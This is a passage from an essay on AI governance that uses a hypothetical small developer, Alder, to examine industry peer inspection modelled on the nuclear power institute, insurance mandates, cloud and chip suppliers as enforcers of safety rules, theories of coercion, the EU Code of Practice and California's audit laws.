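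These cases suggest conditions that Alder could reasonably insist on. The body should publish its criteria in advance and state them precisely enough that two competent testers would usually agree. Companies that would profit from Alder's failure should not run the test or hold a majority on the committee that writes it. The body should also notify Alder of any adverse finding, give its reasons, and allow an appeal to somebody independent. Antitrust law by itself does not impose that last condition, but without it, it would be hard to show that the other two had been met.

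Even a body that met all these conditions would do better not to make supply depend on its certificate. Members may truthfully tell customers that Alder has not passed the test. Some customers will leave and others will decide the risk is small, and Alder can argue its case to both. Once all the suppliers agree to refuse uncertified firms, customers can no longer make that decision for themselves.

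### The nuclear institute

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread their instruments, and part of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made a similar mistake without serious damage. Nobody had made sure that the staff at Three Mile Island learned from that incident.

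The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that December. It is a private body in Atlanta, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team of institute staff and employees of other utilities spends about two weeks at each plant, watching operators work and reviewing maintenance records. The institute then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The public doesn't see the ratings, but the chief executives learn at a private meeting how one another's plants have done.

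The political scientist Joseph Rees studied this arrangement in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to a belief, widespread in the industry after 1979, that an accident at any plant would hurt every company that owned one. The public would not distinguish careful operators from careless ones, and regulators might close or restrict every plant. Well-run utilities therefore had a selfish reason to worry about badly run ones, even distant ones. Rees argues that the institute turned this fear into a shared professional standard, so that managers came to feel ashamed of a poor rating.

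American law also makes nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys insurance for the first $500 million or so of harm to the public. If an accident costs more, all the operators must contribute up to about $160 million for each reactor they own. With some 95 reactors, the pool is around $15 billion. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

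Shame did not work on the Philadelphia Electric Company, which owned the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The institute had criticised the plant for years, and the company had promised improvements but delivered little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal body that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The institute then changed its approach. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's leadership that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and he blamed senior management. The company's two top executives left within months, and the commission let the plant restart in 1989.

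At Peach Bottom, peer pressure worked only after a public regulator had closed the plant. While the reactors were running, the managers could ignore bad reports. Once the reactors were losing money every day and the company needed to convince the commission that it had changed, the board found it very hard to dismiss Pate's opinion of the company's management. Rees himself thinks the institute's influence depends on the commission's backing.

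### Insurance as a way to make everyone join

No statute requires a utility to join the institute, but staying out would be difficult. The commission requires each operator to carry about $1 billion of insurance to pay for making a reactor safe and cleaning it up after an accident. Operators usually buy this insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers. It expects them to be members of the institute and takes the institute's ratings into account when it sets premiums.

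A utility needs insurance to keep its licence, and it needs to accept peer inspection to get insurance on ordinary terms. An operator could in principle look for another insurer, but few would want to cover a single reactor whose owner had refused inspection by the industry's experts. Membership is therefore nearly compulsory, although it is formally voluntary.

An operator cannot easily comply without joining, even if it hires excellent inspectors of its own. That is rather harsh, but there is some excuse for it. The body's inspectors are valuable partly because they have seen all the other plants, and each member has to open its own plant so that the others can learn from it. An operator that only hired private inspectors would learn from everyone else's accidents without sharing its own. But a duty to report accidents would deal with this free-riding.

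### Evidence on safety

American reactors have become much more reliable since 1979. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. No American commercial reactor has had another core meltdown.

It is hard to tell how much of this the institute caused, because every plant joined and there are no non-members to compare with. In the same years, the commission was also tightening its rules and stationing inspectors at the plants. Owners had a strong financial reason to avoid shutdowns too, since an idle reactor earns nothing. The economist Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not get worse when utilities sold plants to companies that competed to sell electricity,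 and on some measures may have improved. That fits the view that money explains part of the trend. Meltdowns are also so rare that decades without one are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

The institute has also missed serious dangers. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the source of the unheeded warning in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. A steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the pressure. Neither peer nor federal inspectors had caught the damage in time, and the commission had agreed to let the plant run several weeks past the inspection date it had first wanted.

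Outsiders can't easily judge the institute's work because so much of it is secret. Secrecy makes managers more likely to admit mistakes, since the admission won't appear in a newspaper. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the commission to withhold the institute's reports from the public, partly to keep the information coming. But people who live near a plant with a poor rating may never learn of the rating, though they bear more of the risk than any rival utility does.

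The institute still inspects all American commercial reactors, accredits the training of their staff, and shares lessons from accidents with operators abroad through a world association founded after the Chernobyl disaster. In 2011, the commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that oil companies create a similar body to supplement government oversight.

### Why the two bodies look so different

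The nuclear utilities could describe the institute as self-protection, because each would suffer from another's accident. The gas association could have made a similar argument, because a heater that poisoned a family would damage gas's reputation and people might switch to oil or electricity. A shared reputation therefore doesn't explain why one arrangement seems acceptable and the other suspicious.

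A better test is to ask who gains if the outsider closes. The six manufacturers that Radiant Burners sued could pick up any sale it lost. In 1979, by contrast, most American utilities were regional monopolies whose prices state officials controlled. A utility in Florida gained no customers when Peach Bottom shut down, so its engineers had little reason to fail a good plant. They also had a strong reason not to pass a bad one, because the utility would have to explain another embarrassing shutdown.

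Self-protection also explains why the utilities want to inspect one another's plants better than it explains why they have a right to. A restaurant's owners may suffer if the one next door poisons its customers, because the whole street gets a bad name, but this gives them no right to inspect their neighbour's kitchen. Nuclear plants should be inspected because they could directly harm the people who live near them. The utilities' shared losses make them attentive inspectors, but would not justify compelling anybody if the plants were harmless.

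The public regulator accounts for much of the remaining difference. Only the commission can take away a reactor's licence, and it must follow public rules and answer to courts. A utility that thinks its rating is unfair can keep running its plant and argue with its insurer. Without the commission, the other utilities' refusal to insure a plant would look much like the refusal to supply gas to a heater. If a state commission had supervised the gas tests and heard the manufacturer's appeal, a utility that refused to connect a heater that failed the tests would have seemed more like a building inspector.

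But a regulator is not enough if it merely adopts what the industry gives it. Many cities turned the electrical code into law, including the exclusion that the steel companies had won by packing a meeting. The nuclear commission had a milder version of this problem. Congress told it in 1982 to address the training of plant staff, but it relied on the institute's accreditation programme until a federal appeals court held in 1990 that it had to issue binding requirements.

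### Whether insurance could do the same for frontier AI

Voluntary membership backed by compulsory insurance appeals to people who want safety rules for AI quickly but doubt that a government agency could write them. The obvious objection is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can inspect a company, charge it more for taking risks, make it pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover it if it is careless. It can also fund research into safer methods. The paper also reports sceptics' evidence that some insurers charged too little to win customers, or taught customers to tick boxes and hide information.

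Insurance might help with a company like Alder. On the figures used earlier, spending $4 million a year on security would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion theft from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. But Alder has only $50 million to lose, so the security would save it an expected $45,000 a year in damages, far less than the security costs. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because a court cannot collect more than the company owns.

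Now suppose the law makes Alder buy $1 billion of cover, and the insurer charges what it expects to pay out. The premium is $1 million a year with poor security and $100,000 with good security. Alder would save $900,000 a year by improving, which is twenty times its previous incentive but still less than the security costs. The saving would match that cost only if Alder had to buy about $4.4 billion of cover. Alternatively, the insurer could refuse to cover Alder until it secured its weights. That would work with a much smaller policy, provided that Alder may not operate without one, but it would give the insurer the kind of power that the gas utilities had.

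Cristian Trout, the paper's author, does not expect ordinary insurers to bring this about unprompted. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies. Trout recommends a legal insurance mandate limited to catastrophic risks that insurers usually exclude, with a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, covering a few major developers. He would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they insure, because they have little reason to be strict with their owners. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research.

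Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They draw on cybersecurity, where insurance has done less to make companies careful than its supporters had hoped. Cyber insurers have many claims to learn from, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to set Alder's premium. Nuclear insurers also have few accidents to study, but they insure reactors that change slowly and that inspectors have watched for decades.

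The differences between the industries also affect fairness. AI developers compete for the same customers, so an inspector borrowed from a rival might learn Alder's trade secrets and would work for a company that gains if Alder fails. A mutual owned by the largest developers could set conditions that were easy for them to meet but not for Alder. American law exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law where states regulate it, but the exemption does not cover boycotts, so a court might still ask whether the owners had agreed to shut Alder out.

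Trout's proposed mandate might never apply to Alder, since it covers a few major developers. If a legislature extended the mandate to small developers, it could keep the inspections and remove much of the danger of exclusion. Inspectors could work for the insurer and have no ties to any developer. A public regulator could approve the security conditions and hear appeals, and the insurer could have a duty to cover any company that met the conditions. Alder would then have to buy a policy and pass an inspection, but it would not have to join its competitors' association.

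## Cloud and chip suppliers as enforcers of AI safety rules

A cloud company could make Alder guard its weights by adding a clause to their contract, because Alder already depends on it for compute and would find it hard to refuse. An insurer could do this only if the law first forced Alder to buy a policy. Some researchers want governments to use cloud companies' leverage for AI safety. Suppliers already police their customers to some extent, but mostly to keep compute away from China.

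### Why compute is easy to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing power is the most practical input to AI to govern because chips are physical objects, while datasets, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. The owner of a chip can keep other people from using it and can measure how much work it does. Only a few companies design and make the most advanced chips.

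Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The overall cloud computing market, of which AI makes up about a third, is a little less concentrated. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports shares of 26 per cent for Amazon, 19 for Microsoft and 16 for Google. Oracle and Alibaba have 4 per cent each, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

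Chip design is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute. A trade summary, *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), puts Nvidia's share above 60 per cent and attributes most of the rest to Google and Amazon, which design their own chips.

If Amazon, Microsoft and Google all turned Alder away, it could still approach the companies that hold the other 39 per cent of the cloud market. But many of those companies buy their chips from Nvidia. If Nvidia, Google and Amazon agreed that none of their chips should serve Alder, it would have almost no other source of computing power.

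Restricting access to compute is less effective at controlling small models, some of which may be dangerous. Suppose Alder rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for twelve weeks at $2 per chip per hour, about $4 million in total. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Alder's run would be about 3 per cent of that size, and a run at the threshold would cost it some $140 million, more than eleven times its yearly revenue.

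### Four jobs for a cloud company

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies take on four roles for AI regulators, similar to duties that banks and airlines already have. Banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious payments, and airlines must keep passenger records and sometimes deny boarding.

1. Securing. The cloud company protects its buildings and networks so that nobody can steal customers' models.

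2. Keeping records. It notes which customers used how much compute, which helps investigators trace the source of an incident.

3. Verifying. It checks customers' identities and some facts about what they are doing, such as whether a job is large enough to need reporting.

4. Enforcing. It limits or cuts off compute for customers who break the rules. It might refuse to run an unlicensed model, or shut down one that was spreading like a computer worm.

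Alder would probably welcome better security, since a thief would have to get past the cloud company's defenses as well as Alder's to steal its weights. Verifying compliance is harder. Cloud companies can probably tell from billing and basic hardware data whether a customer is training a model or running one, and on what scale. But Heim and colleagues found that the companies could not confirm that a customer had run a particular safety test without seeing its code and data. More research might produce "confidential computing" services that let Alder prove it ran the test without revealing anything else. Until then, someone else has to inspect the model, and the cloud company can only ask for the inspector's certificate.

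In this proposal, the cloud company acts as an intermediary between developers and a public regulator. The law sets the rules, and the company reports violations and takes actions that the regulator has specified in advance. This avoids most of the objections to rule by competitors. The scheme also covers firms that train models in their own data centres. Otherwise, it would apply only to companies that rent computing power and would exempt Alder's largest rivals, which own their data centres. Alder itself would fall outside the scheme, which applies only to customers whose computing jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

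Sastry and colleagues also want to leave small users alone. They warn that control over compute could concentrate power, and they recommend procedural safeguards and limiting such controls to risks that justify acting before harm occurs. But they use "policymaker" for both legislators and decision-makers at AI companies, adding only that such authorities should ideally be legitimate. For Alder, it matters a great deal whether legislators or AI companies write the rule.

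### What the rules require in late 2026

American law matters most here because American companies design most of the chips. The main new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips, but many rented them from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding the export ban through such rentals.

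National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The limit corresponds to roughly 760 H100s. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and treat a refusal to give information as a warning sign. The data centre also needs permission if it later starts serving such customers. Data centres that were already serving them had 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

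If Alder had its headquarters in Shanghai and rented its 1,000 chips in Malaysia, they would exceed the limit. If Alder were Canadian, it could rent the same chips without a licence, even if it kept its weights on an open server. The rule depends on where a company comes from, regardless of how it tests or guards its models.

It is also unclear whether BIS had the authority to make the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, and that it had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, but it had not become law when the rule appeared. BIS also claims that its rules have banned some of this renting since 2023, which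 surprised many of the companies involved, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Someone who thinks the restriction is wise could still object that Congress should have authorised it and that companies should have had clear notice.

Cloud companies operating inside the United States face fewer requirements. The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that they verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained powerful models. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, on which the proposal partly relied. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2026, objects that cloud companies still had no binding duty to verify their customers.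 Its example is Shenzhen University, which used restricted chips through Amazon's cloud until Reuters journalists noticed this use in Chinese procurement documents.

BIS also used the November rule to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system. It had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rescission removed an export control on model weights, which was the part of the rule closest to the worry about theft from Alder. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a later draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

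The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. In November 2026 it was still a bill, and Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill. The committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and site visits could satisfy it. The act would not let anyone disable a smuggled chip. But *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (Infobae, 2026) reports that one of the act's sponsors, Bill Foster, plans a stricter bill for 2027. Advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before going online. Whoever issued those licences could stop Alder's work without the cloud company's help.

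Nvidia is introducing location checks that the law does not yet require. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that at the end of November the company announced it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which identifies chips and shows where they are. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce these terms or what will happen to customers that break them. A cloud company in Brazil that depends on Nvidia therefore cannot know what it risks by refusing, or to whom it could appeal.

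### Three conditions a cloud company might set

These measures mostly concern location and nationality. A cloud company that wanted to use its contracts to promote safety could instead ask customers to prove who they are, pass a safety evaluation if their training run exceeds some threshold, or join the safety body.

| Condition | Conduct others cannot check | Theft and misuse | Competitive pressure |
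|---|---|---|---|
| Prove identity | Shows who is responsible, but not what the model can do | Makes it harder for thieves to rent chips for a stolen model | No effect |
| Pass an evaluation above a compute threshold | Tests the largest models, but would miss Alder's if the threshold were 10²⁶ operations | Helps if the evaluation includes security | Some relief if every large developer must allow the same time |
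| Join the safety body | Inspectors examine Alder's model | Alder must meet the security standard | Alder must test for the full period |

Checking customers' identities restrains the thieves if Alder's weights are stolen, because they still need chips to run them. It barely burdens Alder, so there is little objection to it apart from privacy. Its main weakness is that a small model may need so few chips that the thieves can buy their own.

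Requiring evaluations would deal more directly with dangerous models. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ operations would cover Alder, but also many companies whose models endanger nobody. A regulator could add a second test based on what a model can do, which would require an evaluation for a small model trained to design proteins but not for a large one trained to translate novels. The cloud company can't tell from its billing data what a model can do, so it would have to rely on Alder's description or an outside inspector.

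Membership seems the most effective condition because it requires inspections, a security standard and a testing period, which cover all three forms of passive risk. The cloud company could require these from Alder without requiring membership, and accept an independent auditor's report as proof. It would lose only the dues and Alder's agreement to the members' future decisions.

### When a refusal to supply is coercive

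Suppose the cloud company still tells Alder that it will renew the contract only if Alder joins. Under the test in Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969), the company coerces Alder if it threatens a consequence to make Alder join, the consequence makes staying out a much worse choice than before, and Alder joins to avoid it.

Whether the company is making a threat depends on what its proposal is compared with, as it did for the slave owner who proposed to skip a beating. When what people normally do differs from what morality expects of them, Nozick compared the proposal with whichever course the recipient would prefer. In one of his examples, an addict's regular dealer announces that he will supply drugs only if the addict beats somebody up. Morality does not require the dealer to supply drugs, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so the announcement is a threat.

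Alder likewise prefers the usual arrangement, in which its supplier renews the contract every year. On Nozick's test it has therefore received a threat, even if nine other suppliers would take its business. The threat is weak with that many suppliers, though, because Alder would probably switch and lose perhaps a week moving its data. If three suppliers controlled the whole market and made the announcement together, Alder would lose all its compute by staying out, so it would join, and the case would meet every one of Nozick's conditions. Oddly, the same clause might be a threat to Alder but only an unattractive offer to a developer that has never rented a chip, because that developer has no usual arrangement to lose.

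Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) avoids this by using what a person is entitled to as the baseline, regardless of the past. On his account, a proposal is coercive only if it would leave the person worse off than this baseline and gives them no acceptable alternative to accepting. In the market with ten suppliers, Alder has no right to a renewal and can turn to nine others, so nobody coerces it.

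In the market with three suppliers, Alder plainly has no acceptable alternative, but it is less clear that the suppliers would leave it worse off than it is entitled to be. If each may refuse any customer, they could argue that three permissible refusals do not add up to a wrong. Alder could answer that it was entitled to three separate decisions and that an agreement takes those away, as the heater manufacturer complained when the gas utilities refused to supply its customers. Alder's argument is stronger, at least where competition law gives buyers that protection. But Alder would have no such complaint if each supplier had reviewed Alder's security and independently decided not to supply it.

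A statute could change what Alder is entitled to. If the law banned renting compute to any developer that had failed a security inspection, Alder would have no claim to compute after failing one, and its suppliers would not be coercing it by obeying the law. The coercion would come from the legislature, which would have to justify the ban.

Both accounts suggest that suppliers would struggle to enforce safety rules without coercion. If Alder can easily switch to another supplier, a refusal doesn't coerce Alder, but it doesn't protect anyone from Alder's model either. A refusal is likely to work only if Alder can't easily find another supplier, and then the refusal needs the kind of justification a law would need.

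### The power to cut someone off

Philip Pettit would object even if the cloud company renewed Alder's contract every year without conditions. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that people are dominated, and therefore unfree, when somebody else can interfere with their choices at will, even if that person never does. The slave of a kind master may go years without an order or a beating, but he still has to keep his master's goodwill.

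Alder might have to do something similar. Its managers might avoid criticising the cloud company in public, or might drop a product that competed with one of the cloud company's. Neither test for coercion would detect this, because nobody has made a proposal. Kant had a related worry about cases like Otto's, in which the neighbour keeps her hay only because Otto is generous.

The usual objection is that this makes almost everyone unfree. Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that any large enough group of people could combine against any individual, so if the ability to interfere is enough for domination, everyone is dominated. This is a serious problem for the general theory, but less serious when the theory is applied to three suppliers that already sit on a committee together. They could quickly agree to exclude Alder, whereas a crowd of strangers would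 first have to organise. However, Pettit's account needs a sharp distinction between these two cases that does not exist.

On Pettit's view, the remedy is to limit the supplier's discretion. A contract could list the grounds for termination and let an outside arbitrator decide whether they apply. Alder would then know that it could not lose its compute just by losing the supplier's goodwill. The same objection applies to governments. If every chip had to check a licence before going online, an official who could revoke licences at will would have more power over Alder than any cloud company has.

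### The supplier's reply

A company has a weaker claim to refuse customers on a whim if they cannot easily get what it supplies elsewhere. In an ordinary market, the cloud company could reasonably say that it paid for the data centres and should be as free to choose its customers as Alder is to choose its suppliers. But freedom of contract has long had exceptions. English common law required innkeepers with room to accept any traveller who could pay, unless they had a good reason to refuse, partly because a person turned away at night might have nowhere else to sleep.

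The company's better argument is that it should not help anyone do harm. If its engineers find that Alder's model is giving customers instructions for growing a dangerous virus, it can't excuse itself by saying it only rents out the machines. It should stop running the model, even if no statute requires it to.

This duty gives suppliers little reason to agree on a boycott, because each supplier has it separately and can act on its own evidence. It applies equally to members of the safety body, so a supplier that dropped Alder for poor security while serving a member with worse security could hardly claim to be acting on it. The duty also gives suppliers no reason to insist on membership, because Alder's failure to pay dues harms nobody. Suppliers' motives need scrutiny too, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models and may gain when a smaller developer loses its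 compute.

### Access duties and other remedies

Published criteria are the easiest protection to provide. If Alder knows that the company requires encryption and an annual inspection, it can budget for them or look for another supplier before it starts a training run. The criteria can't be so detailed that attackers could learn from them which weaknesses nobody checks for, but a supplier can usually describe the standard without describing every test.

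An appeal is worth much more if it is quick. Suppose the company suspends Alder by mistake, and each of Alder's forty employees costs $500 a working day. Idle staff would cost Alder $400,000 during a four-week appeal and $2.6 million, more than a fifth of its revenue, during a six-month one. The company still has to be able to act at once if thieves are copying the weights, so a sensible arrangement would allow immediate suspension but require an independent reviewer to confirm the decision within a week. Alder would keep access to its saved work throughout, unless that access was the source of the danger.

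A non-discrimination duty would go further by requiring large suppliers to serve anyone who meets the published safety conditions, on the same terms as comparable customers. A supplier's own AI division would have to meet the same conditions before using its chips. This would remove most of the advantage of writing a rule that only large firms can satisfy. Suppliers could still refuse developers that fail the conditions, and a regulator would still have to check that the conditions improve safety.

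Governments could also build data centres and rent out compute, so that developers refused by private suppliers could stay in business. If 300 small developers each wanted 1,000 chips for twelve weeks a year, a public centre in constant use would need about 69,000 chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $2 billion before buildings and power. That is a lot for most governments, though Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's yearly investment in AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion. The public centre would need safety conditions too, or every developer that private suppliers had rejected for good reason would go there, but at least those conditions would be set by an authority that answers to voters.

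Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman make the general case for such measures in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into layers, from chips and cloud computing up to models and applications. A company that controls a lower layer can favour its own products in the layers above. American law has dealt with similar power in railways, telephones and electricity by making companies serve all customers on equal terms, or barring them from businesses that compete with their customers. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply both rules to AI and add public alternatives to private suppliers.

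Jonathan Barnett, a law professor, argued in 2026 against intervening early in AI markets. Regulators may mistake a temporary lead for lasting power. Rules that limit what cloud companies may do with their data centres could also discourage them from building more, or from investing in young developers that can't afford compute. That would hurt companies like Alder, which the rules are supposed to help.

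The market figures partly support both sides. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google gained three percentage points of the cloud market in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Amazon lost three, and that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. These changes are signs of competition. But both newcomers also develop AI models, so they may have the same reasons as the older suppliers to disadvantage a rival. The five largest owners of AI compute also increased their combined share by eight percentage points in less than two years.

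A narrow access duty might satisfy both sides better than regulating the whole cloud business. It could apply only when suppliers with, say, half the market adopt a common safety condition, and could require them to publish the condition, accept proof of compliance from non-members and allow appeals. If Barnett is right and competition continues, suppliers may never reach that threshold, and the duty would not affect them. If they do reach it, the duty would protect Alder when it has the fewest alternatives. The duty would not by itself make the suppliers' agreement lawful.

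## AI developers outside a voluntary code: the European Union and California

Suppliers can put pressure on Alder because it needs their compute. Public authorities have tried the gentler approach of publishing a safety standard that developers are free to refuse and giving a legal advantage to those that accept it. The European Union did this with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and California with a scheme for independent audits in September 2026. A company that turns down the European Code must still obey a binding law on the same subjects, whereas turning down a Californian audit breaks no rule.

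### The AI Act and the Code

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. Each company must document how it built the model, give information about the model to businesses that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce any serious dangers they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a model below that threshold because of its capabilities. Alder's training run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 30 per cent of the threshold, so if Alder sold in Europe it would probably have to do the paperwork but not meet the safety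 requirements.

Developers owe these duties whether or not their models have hurt anyone. The tests address conduct that outsiders cannot check, and the security duty addresses theft. The duties also ease competitive pressure somewhat, since every large developer that sells in Europe must spend time on tests.

The Act states the duties broadly. For example, it requires an adequate level of cybersecurity but doesn't list the necessary precautions. The Code fills in such details. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Developers, academics and civil society groups also took part, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies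 only to those with systemic risk. The Code is not binding, but the Commission and a board of member states have confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, have the model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit is $600 million. For Alder it is €15 million, which is more than the company earns in a year, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

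### Meta, xAI and the price of not signing

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and small companies such as the French start-up Pleias. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

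Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reports that the company said it supported AI safety but regarded the copyright provisions as overreach.

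xAI's choice is a real case of a company accepting safety rules without accepting everything that comes with them. It still has to meet the Act's copyright and transparency duties, but it can do so in its own way. Even a company with no systemic-risk model may sign the safety chapter, so Alder could commit itself to those rules and leave the others alone. Alder's own safety body offers no such choice.

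Meta has the same duties under the Act as a company that signed the Code. The European Commission tells developers outside the Code to demonstrate compliance by other means. In its guidelines, it suggests that they compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the differences. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information. Suppose that Meta and a signatory both use an unusual method to test whether a model can help somebody build a weapon. If the Code describes the method, the signatory only has to show that it carried out the test properly, whereas Meta might have to show that the method itself is sound.

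Much of this extra work comes from checking something unfamiliar, and Meta can hardly call that a punishment. Meta would be worse off if the Commission in practice accepted only methods that resembled the Code's, because it would then have to follow a text that no parliament had passed. Kaplan's complaint matters most in that case. If the Code does go beyond the Act, the Commission could end up holding Meta to duties that European legislators never imposed. The Code remains voluntary only if the Commission will accept a different method that works equally well. Meta could take that argument to the EU's Court of Justice, which can review the fines.

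Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine. The Commission also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented all their commitments as acting in good faith. The enforcement powers are too new for decided cases to show how much signing helps a developer.

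### What California asks of auditors and developers

California's governor signed two bills about AI audits on 9 September 2026. SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which will be auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. They may charge the developer a market rate, but the fee must not depend on the audit's result.

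Under the statute, nobody needs an audit to develop or sell AI in California, and failing to follow a standard does not by itself make anyone liable. The statute offers audited developers only one legal benefit. If somebody later sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

The people AB 1405 binds without their consent are auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone selling an audit of a company's AI controls under state law must register first, starting in 2029. Registered auditors may not have a financial interest that would bias them, check their own work or seek a job with the company during the audit. They must tell the company what they could not examine. An auditor facing removal from the register gets written notice and a chance to contest it.

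These rules help Alder, which could use an outside auditor to prove its model safe without joining its competitors' association. They would also give customers more reason to trust a report that Alder had paid for. But finding an auditor would be difficult. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), trade groups told legislators that the present supply of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent". Audits also wouldn't help Alder if only large companies could afford them.

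Suppose Alder goes without an audit, and a criminal uses its model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital sues, claiming Alder's safeguards were careless. Alder cannot tell the jury that independent experts approved its safeguards, so it has to rely on its own engineers. The hospital's lawyers may add that most similar companies had audits. The statute doesn't make Alder liable for not having one, but a jury might still consider that careless. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* raised a similar concern while the bill was pending, urging lawmakers not to create premature expectations about who should certify companies' good faith.

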